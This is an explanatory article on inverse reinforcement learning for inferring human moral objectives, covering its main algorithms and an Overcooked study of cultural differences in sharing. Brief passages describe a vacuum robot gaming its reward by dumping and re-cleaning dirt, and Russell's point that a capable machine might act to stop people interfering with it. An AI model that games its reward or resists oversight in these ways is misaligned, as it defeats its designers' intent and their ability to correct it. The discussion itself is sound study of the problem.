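# Inverse reinforcement learning and heuristics as ways to infer human moral objectives for AI systems

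## What does it mean to infer a moral objective from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of artificial intelligence methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. These methods take a record of behaviour and produce a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, where higher is better for the agent pursuing that reward. Engineers have used IRL for tasks like driving and helicopter flight, where a skilled person can show what good performance looks like but would struggle to write it down. Some researchers have proposed using it for morality as well. An AI system would observe how people behave, infer what they care about and take its objectives from the result, so that nobody would have to spell out human morality in advance.

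People forget things when they spell out objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig about a vacuum robot. Its designer wants a clean floor but rewards the robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot therefore earns the most reward by cleaning up some dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

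The difficulty with longer rules is that somebody has to weigh the items against each other. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), imagines writing a reward function for a self-driving car. It would have to cover red lights, pavements, pedestrians and everything else a driver attends to, and give each a weight, including exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Most people drive acceptably without ever thinking of such a figure. A moral reward function looks even harder to write by hand. Kasenberg, in *AI Ethics* (2017), points out that it would have to contain the right and wrong thing to do in every possible situation. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) proposes that AI agents should instead learn a moral code roughly as people do, by observing and interacting with others in the community where they operate.

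### States, actions and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning takes its vocabulary from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a programmer supplies the reward function and the system learns behaviour that scores well on it.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment that includes whatever is relevant to the next choice, such as where the robot is, which tiles are dirty, and how full the bin is. Sometimes it has to include some history. In Kasenberg's example, whether a tenant owes rent today depends on whether she has already paid this month, so the state must record payment. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as drive forward or empty the bin. Actions change the state, often with some randomness, since a wheel may slip. A *policy* is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action.

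The reward function, written *R*, gives a number for each step. What matters is usually the total over many steps, and the convention is to count later rewards for less. The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward one step away counts at γ times its face value, a reward two steps away at γ² times. (Many texts call γ the discount factor.) The value of a policy π from a starting state *s₀* is the discounted total that it yields on average:

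$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the state and action at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function and the discount rate together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice.

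Suppose, for illustration, that the vacuum robot's discount factor γ is 0.9, that it earns one point each time it sucks up a pile of dirt, and that three piles lie within reach. Clearing one pile per step and then stopping earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Clearing a single pile, then dumping it and clearing it again on every second step forever, earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + ..., or about 5.26. The robot is therefore maximising its reward correctly when it keeps dumping the dirt. Giving it a point for every step on which the floor is clean would have removed this incentive, but the designer would have had to think of that.

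### Running the problem backwards

IRL infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of the situations a person faced and the actions they took. The learner is given these demonstrations and a Markov decision process with the reward function missing.

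Suppose a driver stops for a pedestrian at the kerb when stopping would delay her by four seconds. On another day, stopping would delay her by ten seconds, and she drives on. This example has two *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation or action that a reward function can weight: whether the pedestrian gets across, and how many seconds the driver loses. Let *w₁* be the reward for letting the pedestrian cross and *w₂* the penalty for each second lost. Her first choice implies that *w₁* is at least 4*w₂*, and her second that it is at most 10*w₂*. Her choices therefore imply that letting a stranger cross is worth between four and ten seconds to her, though she might not have been able to say so if asked.

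That conclusion assumes, among other things, that she saw the pedestrian and acted on what she cares about. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an IRL algorithm must have a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. The simplest model is that people always choose the best available action. With the wrong model, a machine can infer the wrong objective. If it assumes perfect play in chess and sees someone blunder, it would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose, as Russell (2022) remarks in *If We Succeed*.

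Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem under its present name in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) developed the first methods for solving it in Markov decision processes. They had two uses in mind, neither of which concerned morality. One was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert, and the other was scientific study of the reward a natural system pursues. Course slides from McGill University (2024) mention foraging bees and songbirds as examples. A biologist may be confident that a bee's reward increases with nectar and decreases with flight distance, but not know how much weight each has.

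The idea of inferring objectives from behaviour is older than IRL. Economists took the idea of revealed preference from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the first, and enough consistent choices let an economist construct a utility function for her. The pedestrian example works the same way, with seconds in place of money. IRL extends this reasoning to long sequences of choices in which each action changes what is possible next. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objective would make a given controller optimal. Cognitive scientists reached a similar idea because people routinely guess at one another's goals. Arora and Doshi cite work by Baker, Ullman and their colleagues that treats this guessing as *inverse planning*, in which the observer asks which goal would make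 the observed actions a sensible plan.

The usual reason for inferring a reward function instead of simply copying what people do is that a reward function transfers better to new situations. Demonstrations never cover every situation, and Kasenberg adds that the learner may be unable to perform the demonstrator's actions, for instance if the demonstrator has legs and the robot has wheels. A copied policy doesn't help in either case, but a reward function still ranks the options, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it to find a new policy. Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward function intact. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

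Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that stating a reward function is often easier than writing out every step of a policy. But sometimes people can't state the reward either and can only demonstrate the behaviour. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks his students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider driving, where it is fairly easy to name what a driver cares about but hard to write down the trade-offs. In the best-known early success, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

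The argument about transfer is especially strong for morality, because an AI system may face situations that no demonstrator has ever been in.

### Russell's case for keeping the machine uncertain

Russell is largely responsible for the link from helicopters to human values. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers define a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. This works for Go, where the rules define winning. In the real world, Russell argues, designers have very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly, and their errors do more harm as machines become more capable, because a more capable machine is better at achieving whatever objective it has. It may also take steps in advance to stop people from interfering.

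At a conference, Russell (2017) proposed redefining the machine's job using "three simple ideas": the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values; it is initially uncertain what those values are; and human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

Russell points out that uncertainty about the objective changes what a machine should do only when the machine can get more evidence about that objective. Suppose a household robot finds a stack of papers on the floor. It puts an 80% chance on their being rubbish, in which case removing them is worth 1 to the owner, and a 20% chance on her needing them, in which case removing them is worth −3. Throwing them out is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. If the robot can't learn more, it should throw them out, just as it would if it had been given that average as a fixed objective. If it can ask her, and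 asking causes annoyance worth −0.1, it should ask, because it will then remove the papers only if she agrees, which is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average. Under suitable assumptions, the same reasoning gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, since a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misjudged what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this as an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Unlike in plain IRL, the human knows the robot is there and may act to teach it. Researchers are still developing the framework, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

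One can accept that an AI system should be uncertain about human preferences without being fully convinced that behaviour is the best evidence of them. The strength of the second claim depends on what counts as behaviour. Russell includes inaction, commands, requests, artifacts and social structures, so a wheelchair ramp or a law is evidence about human preferences. Under this broad definition the claim is hard to deny, but it no longer gives special support to silently observing people's everyday activity, which is what most IRL methods do.

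A machine that learns a person's reward function need not adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot might infer from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to seek coffee for itself. They instead give the robot the fixed objective of serving the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This distinction is less clear for moral objectives. If a machine infers that people value honesty, its designers might well want it to be honest itself, as well as to help others be honest.

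### Wanting, valuing and being right

The phrase "human values" covers several things that a learner might try to infer. An example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) helps distinguish them. Miriam chooses to get vaccinated, and an IRL system observing her might naturally infer that she finds the state of being vaccinated rewarding.

That is an adequate description of what Miriam *wants*, and it would be enough for a machine that only has to book the appointment. She presumably *values* what the vaccine is for, perhaps her own health or the safety of an elderly father. The difference matters when circumstances change. If a new pill gave better protection, a machine that had learned about her concern for health would suggest it, while a machine that had learned only that she likes being vaccinated would keep booking injections. Health and honesty are both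 values in this sense, and a person's or group's *value system* is the relative weight they give to each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to infer such value systems.

What is *morally right* is a separate question. Suppose Miriam got her dose early by lying about her age. Her behaviour is good evidence that she wanted the vaccine, and some evidence of how she weighs health against honesty. Whether she ought to have lied depends on moral standards, and a system with a moral objective must be able to conclude that she was wrong. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the philosophers' gap between "is" and "ought" to the difference between facts about what people do and standards for what a machine should do.

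Researchers move between these targets rather freely. Russell used "human values" in his slides and "human preferences" in the corresponding place in his book two years later. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* describes agents that learn moral codes from the average behaviour of each cultural group. In every case, IRL recovers a reward function. Whether that function should be called a want, a value or a moral standard depends on whose behaviour the designers recorded, in what kind of situation, and which features they included.

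### Two meanings of "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" has two meanings in this subject. One is a *moral heuristic*, a simple rule for reaching a moral decision that ignores part of the information. People use one when they split a restaurant bill equally without checking who ordered what, or when they go along with whatever most people in the room think is fair.

An *inference shortcut* is a simplification that lets designers obtain an objective without inferring it fully from demonstrations. For example, they might ask people which of two outcomes is better instead of working out the answer from months of observed behaviour. Ng and Russell use "natural heuristics" in a similar sense, to mean rules for picking one reward function when a great many fit the same behaviour.

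The people being observed use moral heuristics and the designers use inference shortcuts, but both can affect what a system infers from the same data. Suppose the designers save effort by assuming that the diner weighed every consideration before she split the bill. Their system will infer that she prefers exactly equal payments, when she may only have wanted to avoid doing arithmetic at the table.

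## How does inverse reinforcement learning work out a reward from behaviour?

The main IRL methods use different criteria for how well a reward explains the recorded behaviour. The earliest required a reward that made every action the best one available. Later methods allow for human mistakes, and much of the technical work since then has been on how to model those mistakes and do the resulting calculations fast enough.

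### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the strictest assumption, that the person always takes the best action and the learner knows what they would do in every state. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let *a₁* be the action the person chooses in each state. The table *P*ₐ₁ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the chosen action, and *P*ₐ lists them for an alternative action *a*. *R* lists the rewards and *V* lists the values, with one entry per state.

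A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so *V* = *R* + γ*P*ₐ₁*V*. Solving for *V* gives (*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a short proof for students, the person's choices are optimal exactly when they lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would. Putting the two facts together gives a test that a candidate reward function must pass for every alternative action:

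$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The symbol ⪰ means that the inequality holds in every state.

Many different rewards can pass this test. Suppose a woman can either help or ignore her neighbour each day, and she always helps. If the two states are "helped" and "unhelped", the test requires only that the reward for "helped" be at least as high as the reward for "unhelped". Rewards of 1 and 0 pass, and so do 100 and 0. Rewards of 0 and 0 also pass, although they imply that she doesn't care whether he is helped. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every policy optimal.

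Ng and Russell therefore proposed two rules for choosing among the remaining reward functions, which The Gradient describes. The first is to choose the function that makes the person's action better than the next best action by the largest margin, with a cap on the size of any reward so that the margin can't grow without limit. The second is to subtract a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero in most states. A computer can solve the combined problem quickly by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints.

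With a cap of 1 and a penalty λ below 2, the method gives the helpful neighbour's "helped" state a reward of +1 and the "unhelped" state −1. With λ above 2, it gives both states zero. Her behaviour determines only which state gets the higher reward, while the designer sets the sizes of the rewards by choosing the cap and the penalty.

The strict assumption also works badly when people have lapses. If she helps on nine days out of ten, helping and ignoring must both have been the best available action, so their rewards must be equal. Someone who nearly always helps would therefore look indifferent. Ng and Russell offered a version that works from recorded sequences instead of a complete policy, but course slides from Brown University (2024) describe their original algorithm as an important first step that wasn't very practical.

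### Matching totals instead of explaining every action

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the assumption that the person succeeds in maximising a reward, and assumes only that they try to. But it requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows, *R*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*), where φ(*s*) lists the features of state *s* and *w* lists their weights.

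This assumption lets the learner summarise a whole policy in a few numbers. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Suppose the only feature is whether the neighbour got help that day, and γ is 0.9. Helping every day gives a feature expectation of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which sums to 10. Helping every second day, starting today, gives about 5.26. The value of a policy is *w* · μ(π), so these two policies are worth 10*w* and 5.26*w*. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same value whatever the weights are. A machine can therefore do as well as the person, by the person's own standards, by matching the person's feature expectations, even if it never learns the weights.

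The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the person outscores that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies tried so far, and finds new weights under which the person outscores every policy in the set by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until no weights give the person more than a negligible lead. The designer can then inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the machine can choose at random among several, in proportions that make its average totals match the person's.

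Abbeel and Ng tested inverse reinforcement learning in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned to reproduce every style. In the rewards it inferred, collisions had a weight of about −0.08 for the nice driver and about +0.23 for the nasty one. The method does not favour the nice driver, so a designer who wants a moral objective has to choose whose driving to record.

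A comparison between two of the other driving styles is more encouraging. One driver went off the road and swerved back to hit cars in the right lane, while the other stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone. Both spent 6% of the recorded time in collision. The swerving driver's weights were much higher for collisions than for any lane position, while the oblivious driver's collision weight was about a hundredth of the weight on being in the middle lane. The method apparently separated malice from indifference by considering what else each driver gave up to crash, which a count of crashes could not have done. This is only suggestive, since Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

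That missing guarantee matters for morality because much of the appeal of a reward function was that it should carry over to new situations. Feature matching ensures good performance in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, but the same weights could lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere. Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can also have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principled way to choose among them.

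### The Boltzmann rule and a coin

Most later methods put a probability on each action instead of declaring one action correct. The standard rule is *Boltzmann rationality*, which takes its name and its formula from statistical physics. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the discounted total that a person can expect if they take action *a* in state *s* and act well from then on. The probability of choosing *a* is

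$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach the perfect chooser that Ng and Russell assumed. Serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones because the probability falls exponentially with the loss.

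With only two options, *A* and *B*, dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_A}}{e^{\beta Q_A} + e^{\beta Q_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_A - Q_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry rule, which statisticians use to estimate the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. Toussaint's *Inverse RL* (2024) gives the version researchers use when a person says which of two recorded behaviours they prefer. This version uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result.

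Now suppose that a person has 100 chances to give a coin to a stranger. She gives it away 73 times and keeps it 27 times. For the moment, assume that each choice stands alone and has no later consequences, so that *Q* is just the immediate reward. The rule then implies

$$\beta\,(R_{\text{give}} - R_{\text{keep}}) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

The inferred reward gap between giving and keeping is about 1 if the designer sets β to 1, and about 0.5 if the designer sets it to 2. The same behaviour therefore fits both a less reliable person and a more reliable one who cares half as much about giving. The 27 kept coins count as mistakes in both cases, though she may have had good reasons for keeping them.

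### Keeping a range of answers

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the Boltzmann rule to deal with the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Previous methods had to settle on one. Ramachandran and Amir thought that a typical record contained too little information for that, so they computed a probability for every candidate instead. The designer starts with a *prior*, a judgement of how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour, and Bayes' theorem updates it:

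$$P(R \mid O) \propto P(R)\; e^{\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)}$$

Here *O* is the recorded list of states and actions, *Q*\* is the value under *R* of taking each action and then behaving in the best possible way, and α has the same role as β. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

In the coin example, with β at 1 and a flat prior, 100 choices give about a 95% probability that the reward gap lies between 0.6 and 1.5. If the person had made only ten choices and given away seven coins, the range would be about −0.4 to 2.5. Because that range includes negative values, it would still be possible that she preferred to keep her money. A method that reports only its best guess would have returned about 0.85 without showing this uncertainty.

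The uncertain machine Russell proposes needs such a range to work out when asking would be worthwhile. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a learner that must act without further information does best by following the optimal policy for the average of the remaining reward functions. The household robot with the stack of papers reasoned the same way when it couldn't ask.

The Bayesian approach includes Ng and Russell's as a special case. If the person is perfectly optimal, the learner knows the full policy, and the prior is a Laplacian distribution that favours rewards near zero, then Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function. Their penalty on large rewards acts as the prior. Other priors suit other problems. For a task with a few goals and many unimportant states, for instance, the designer can choose a prior that favours rewards at the extremes.

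In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and it produced better policies. The demonstrators were two deliberately imperfect simulated agents, one that stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The tests show that the method tolerates these kinds of error, which people may or may not make.

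The drawback is that this method needs a lot of computation. The learner has to work out the best behaviour under each candidate reward function to find that candidate's probability, and there may be many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves from one candidate to a neighbouring one and recomputes the best policy only when the old one stops being optimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor, ValueWalk, which is intended to be faster, and compares it with PolicyWalk on several control tasks.

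### Maximum entropy and planning inside the loop

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching and supplied the missing principle for choosing among the many behaviours with the same totals. They chose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the person's average feature totals and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. "Uncommitted" has a precise meaning here, namely maximum entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. When actions have predictable results, the answer has a familiar form:

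$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}}$$

The path ζ is a complete sequence of states and actions, *f* is its list of feature totals, and θ is the list of weights. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to entire paths instead of single actions.

Applying the Boltzmann rule to whole routes instead of single actions changes the predictions. For example, there might be three equally good routes from *A* to *B*, one on its own road and two that share a road before forking. If a driver applies the rule at each junction, she takes each of the two initial roads half the time, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the forking routes have 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues considered this unequal split a defect of the action-by-action model that Ramachandran and Amir had used, partly because the most rewarding policy may not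 be the most probable. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. Which model is more accurate presumably depends on whether people plan whole routes or decide at each junction.

To find the weights, the computer starts with initial values and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes the recorded behaviour more probable. That direction is the feature totals observed in the data minus the totals that the current weights predict. In the coin example, let the only feature be 1 for giving and 0 for keeping. With a starting weight of zero, the model predicts that the person gives half the time. She gave 73% of the time, so the adjustment is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. A full step moves the weight to 0.23, where the predicted share is 0.557 and the next adjustment is 0.173. After ten steps the weight is about 0.90, and it eventually settles at just under 1, the same answer as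 before.

Predicting the share of coins took one line of arithmetic because each choice stood alone. When an action changes what is possible next, the learner has to solve a planning problem to make the prediction. The number of paths makes it hopeless to list them all: a person with two options at each of 30 steps has over a billion. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the list with a calculation that the learner carries out at every adjustment:

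1. Work backwards from the end. For each state, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from it, using the totals already found for the states that follow.
2. Turn these totals into choice probabilities. An action's probability in a state is the share of the total that comes from paths beginning with that action.
3. Work forwards from the starting state with those probabilities to find how often the person should visit each state.
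4. Multiply the expected visits by each state's features, subtract the result from the observed feature totals, and change the weights accordingly.

The new weights imply different plans, so the learner has to start again from the end of the path. When chance also affects what happens, the original method uses the approximation that randomness has little effect on people's choices. Researchers later developed *maximum causal entropy*, which handles chance properly by letting each choice depend only on what the person could know at that point.

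The data came from the GPS devices of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which recorded over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues described routes with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and inferred how the drivers traded them off. They could express these trade-offs in seconds, as with the driver at the kerb who lets a pedestrian cross. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance drivers travelled, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for weights learned with the action-by-action model. The inferred preferences were therefore informative, but the choice between the two ways of modelling mistakes changed the match by only about one percentage point.

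### Neural networks and adversarial training

All of these applications depended on someone choosing good features, which were then combined in a weighted sum. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the sum with a neural network, which can represent rewards where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, pushing past people in a corridor might usually be rude but right when someone has collapsed at the far end, and a fixed weight on pushing can't capture that. The learner still compares observed with expected visits to each state and uses the difference to adjust the network.

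It also still has to solve the planning problem after every adjustment, which is slow in a large environment and impossible without a model of how the environment works. Adversarial IRL, whose best-known form Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, avoids solving it from scratch each time by training two networks together. One is a policy trained to behave like the person. The other is a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a single step came from the person and not from the policy.

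The approach resembles Abbeel and Ng's loop more than its vocabulary suggests. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes their weight-finding step as training a classifier to tell the expert from every policy found so far, after which the learner looks for a policy that the classifier mistakes for the expert. Adversarial IRL does this with neural networks and small alternating updates. What makes it a way of inferring a reward is the form of the discriminator, which Toussaint gives as

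$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here *s′* is the next state, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the current policy takes action *a* in state *s*. If training succeeds, the policy behaves like the person, and the discriminator can do no better than chance, so it outputs one half. This requires *e*ᶠ to equal π(*a* | *s*). For the coin, *f* would be ln 0.73 ≈ −0.31 for giving and ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31 for keeping, which is again a difference of about 1.

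The function *f* has two parts, *g* and *h*, because an action may be attractive in itself or because of the state it leads to. The designers intend *g* to represent the reward and *h* the value of being in a state, so that *g* remains useful when the environment changes. Toussaint calls this split crucial. The split doesn't solve the general problem that different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

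Adversarial IRL needs no written model of the environment, but the policy must act in the environment, or in a simulation of it, to produce steps for the discriminator to classify. The policy will act badly early in training, which is tolerable for a simulated robot arm. But a system meant to learn moral objectives can't practise by mistreating people, so it would have to train in a simulator, whose designers would have to decide how the simulated people respond.

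### Which methods are in use now

Ng and Russell's linear program and Abbeel and Ng's loop are now mainly of historical and teaching interest, but their assumptions have lasted longer. Oh teaches both algorithms to robotics students. Skalse and Abate identify perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy as the three most common behavioural models in current work. The last two are versions of the exponential rule in the coin example. The two-option form of that rule is standard for learning from people's comparisons, including when developers train language models.

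Research on human values in 2026 still builds on these parts. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives each value its own reward function and represents an agent's value system as a set of weights on those functions. This is Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum, with values in place of driving features. The paper adapts existing IRL and comparison-based algorithms and tests them in simulations of firefighters and of a road network based on Shanghai's.

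### What the designer decides before any data arrive

All of these methods start with choices that the demonstrations don't determine. The coin example is simple enough to show how those choices affect the inferred reward.

The designer first chooses which features to record. Suppose that 60 of the 100 strangers were visibly hungry, and that the person gave coins to 57 of them and to 16 of the other 40, for the same total of 73. If the designer records whether each stranger was hungry, the inferred gap with β at 1 is about 2.9 for hungry strangers and −0.4 for the rest. She strongly prefers giving to hungry strangers and slightly prefers keeping her coin otherwise. If the designer leaves hunger out, the method infers a mild preference for giving to anyone, which is wrong for both groups. Abbeel and Ng showed that when the features miss part of the true reward, the machine's performance falls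 short of the person's by an amount that grows with the largest part missed. The shortfall would be small if the designer left out a slight preference for the middle lane, but could be much larger if the designer left out consent.

Dynamics and the discount rate matter when actions affect what happens later. If strangers sometimes return the favour, giving a coin might make the person's position the next day worth 0.6 more to her. Her behaviour implies a total gap of about 1 between giving and keeping. With γ at 0.9, the expected favour accounts for 0.54 of this gap, so the immediate reward for giving is about 0.46 higher than for keeping. With γ at 0.5, the difference is 0.7. A designer who doesn't know that favours are returned will attribute the whole gap to generosity. In a real problem, the 0.6 would also depend on the rewards that the learner is trying to infer, so every step of the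 inference has to include planning.

How much the learner infers from each choice depends on the behavioural model, including β, and on the options the person is assumed to have considered. Ziebart and colleagues compared each taxi route with a limited set of reasonably good routes, not with every possible one. This made the calculation faster and avoided assuming that drivers had rejected absurd detours.

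Neural networks can take over some of this work, but someone still has to decide what the network can observe and which behaviour to include in the record. The taxi study pooled data from 25 drivers to infer one collective set of preferences, and it discarded roughly 30% of the trips because they were too short, too circular or too noisy. That is reasonable for route planning, but a researcher who filtered a record of moral choices in the same way might discard the cases where people hesitated or changed their minds.

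## What has inverse reinforcement learning recovered from moral behaviour so far?

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to helping, fairness and conflicts between values, mostly with simulated agents in small artificial worlds. The most direct evidence from people comes from a cooking game in which players could help a stranger at some disadvantage to themselves. The method can also recover preferences that few people would call moral, such as how taxi drivers weigh motorway miles against left turns.

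### Sharing onions with a stranger

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had described Latino culture in the US as more collectivist.

The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about preparing meals against the clock. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen. Three onions made a soup, each soup delivered earned its chef 10 points, and a round lasted 60 seconds. The left-hand chef had a short walk from the onions to the stove, and the right-hand chef had a long one. The left-hand chef could help the other by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this took time away from making their own soup. The right-hand chef was a computer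 program, though the researchers did not tell the participants this. It called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, every participant had the easier side. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (SD 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (SD 0.21). The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but only about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The groups overlapped a great deal, so ethnicity would have been a poor predictor of how much a participant shared.

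The participants switched to the harder side for the second round. The program helped a randomly chosen half of them and ignored the rest. When they returned to the easier side for the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first round, and the others shared about as much as before.

This change complicates inferring a fixed reward function. Players behaved differently with the chefs and onions in the same places, depending on how someone had treated them a minute earlier. The state would have to include that history as well as the positions, just as it had to include whether the tenant had already paid her rent. Oliveira and colleagues trained their learner only on the first round, so its results describe people whom the other chef had neither helped nor ignored.

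### Turning the onions into a reward

The researchers cut each first round into short recordings, which began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. This produced 2,958 recordings, of which 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. The researchers sorted the recordings by the participant's ethnicity into one dataset per group. They also made two reference datasets, one containing only sharing and the other only cooking.

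The learner used maximum entropy deep IRL. Its neural network received 18 numbers describing the kitchen and returned a reward. The researchers picked these features by hand and adjusted the selection according to how training went. Some gave the chef's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove. Others recorded whether an onion was on the bridge, in the pot, in the chef's hands or in the other chef's.

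The inferred rewards broadly agree with how people played. Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for onions in the pot, which is how players score. The function trained on Latino participants gave more reward than the one trained on White participants for an onion on the bridge and for the other chef holding one. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef holding an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

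To summarise each reward function in one number, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a *sharing ratio*, after rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step while sharing an onion}}{\text{average reward per step while cooking one}}$$

The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio and the one trained only on cooking had the lowest. The agents trained on Latino and White participants fell between them, with the higher ratio for the agent trained on Latino participants. Even the agent that never shared had a ratio above zero, because sharing and cooking both involve rewarding steps such as holding an onion. The ratio therefore measures how favourably a reward function rates sharing, not the fraction of onions an agent gives away.

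The order of the four ratios is reassuring but unsurprising, because a learner trained on more sharing would be expected to rate sharing higher. The size of the difference between the two groups is harder to interpret. Men shared more than women in the first round, and the researchers estimated that this effect was about twice as large as the cultural one. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. The cultural difference remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender and political orientation, but they trained the reward functions on unadjusted recordings. Some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may therefore come from gender.

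Each function also describes a group's average, which may not match anyone in the group. The average is 0.25 onions per soup if every player shares one onion for every four soups, but also if a quarter of the players share one onion per soup and the rest share nothing. Someone designing an assistant for one of these players would want to know which case applied, but couldn't tell from a single pooled reward function. Pooling also gives more influence to players who handled more onions, since each onion adds a recording.

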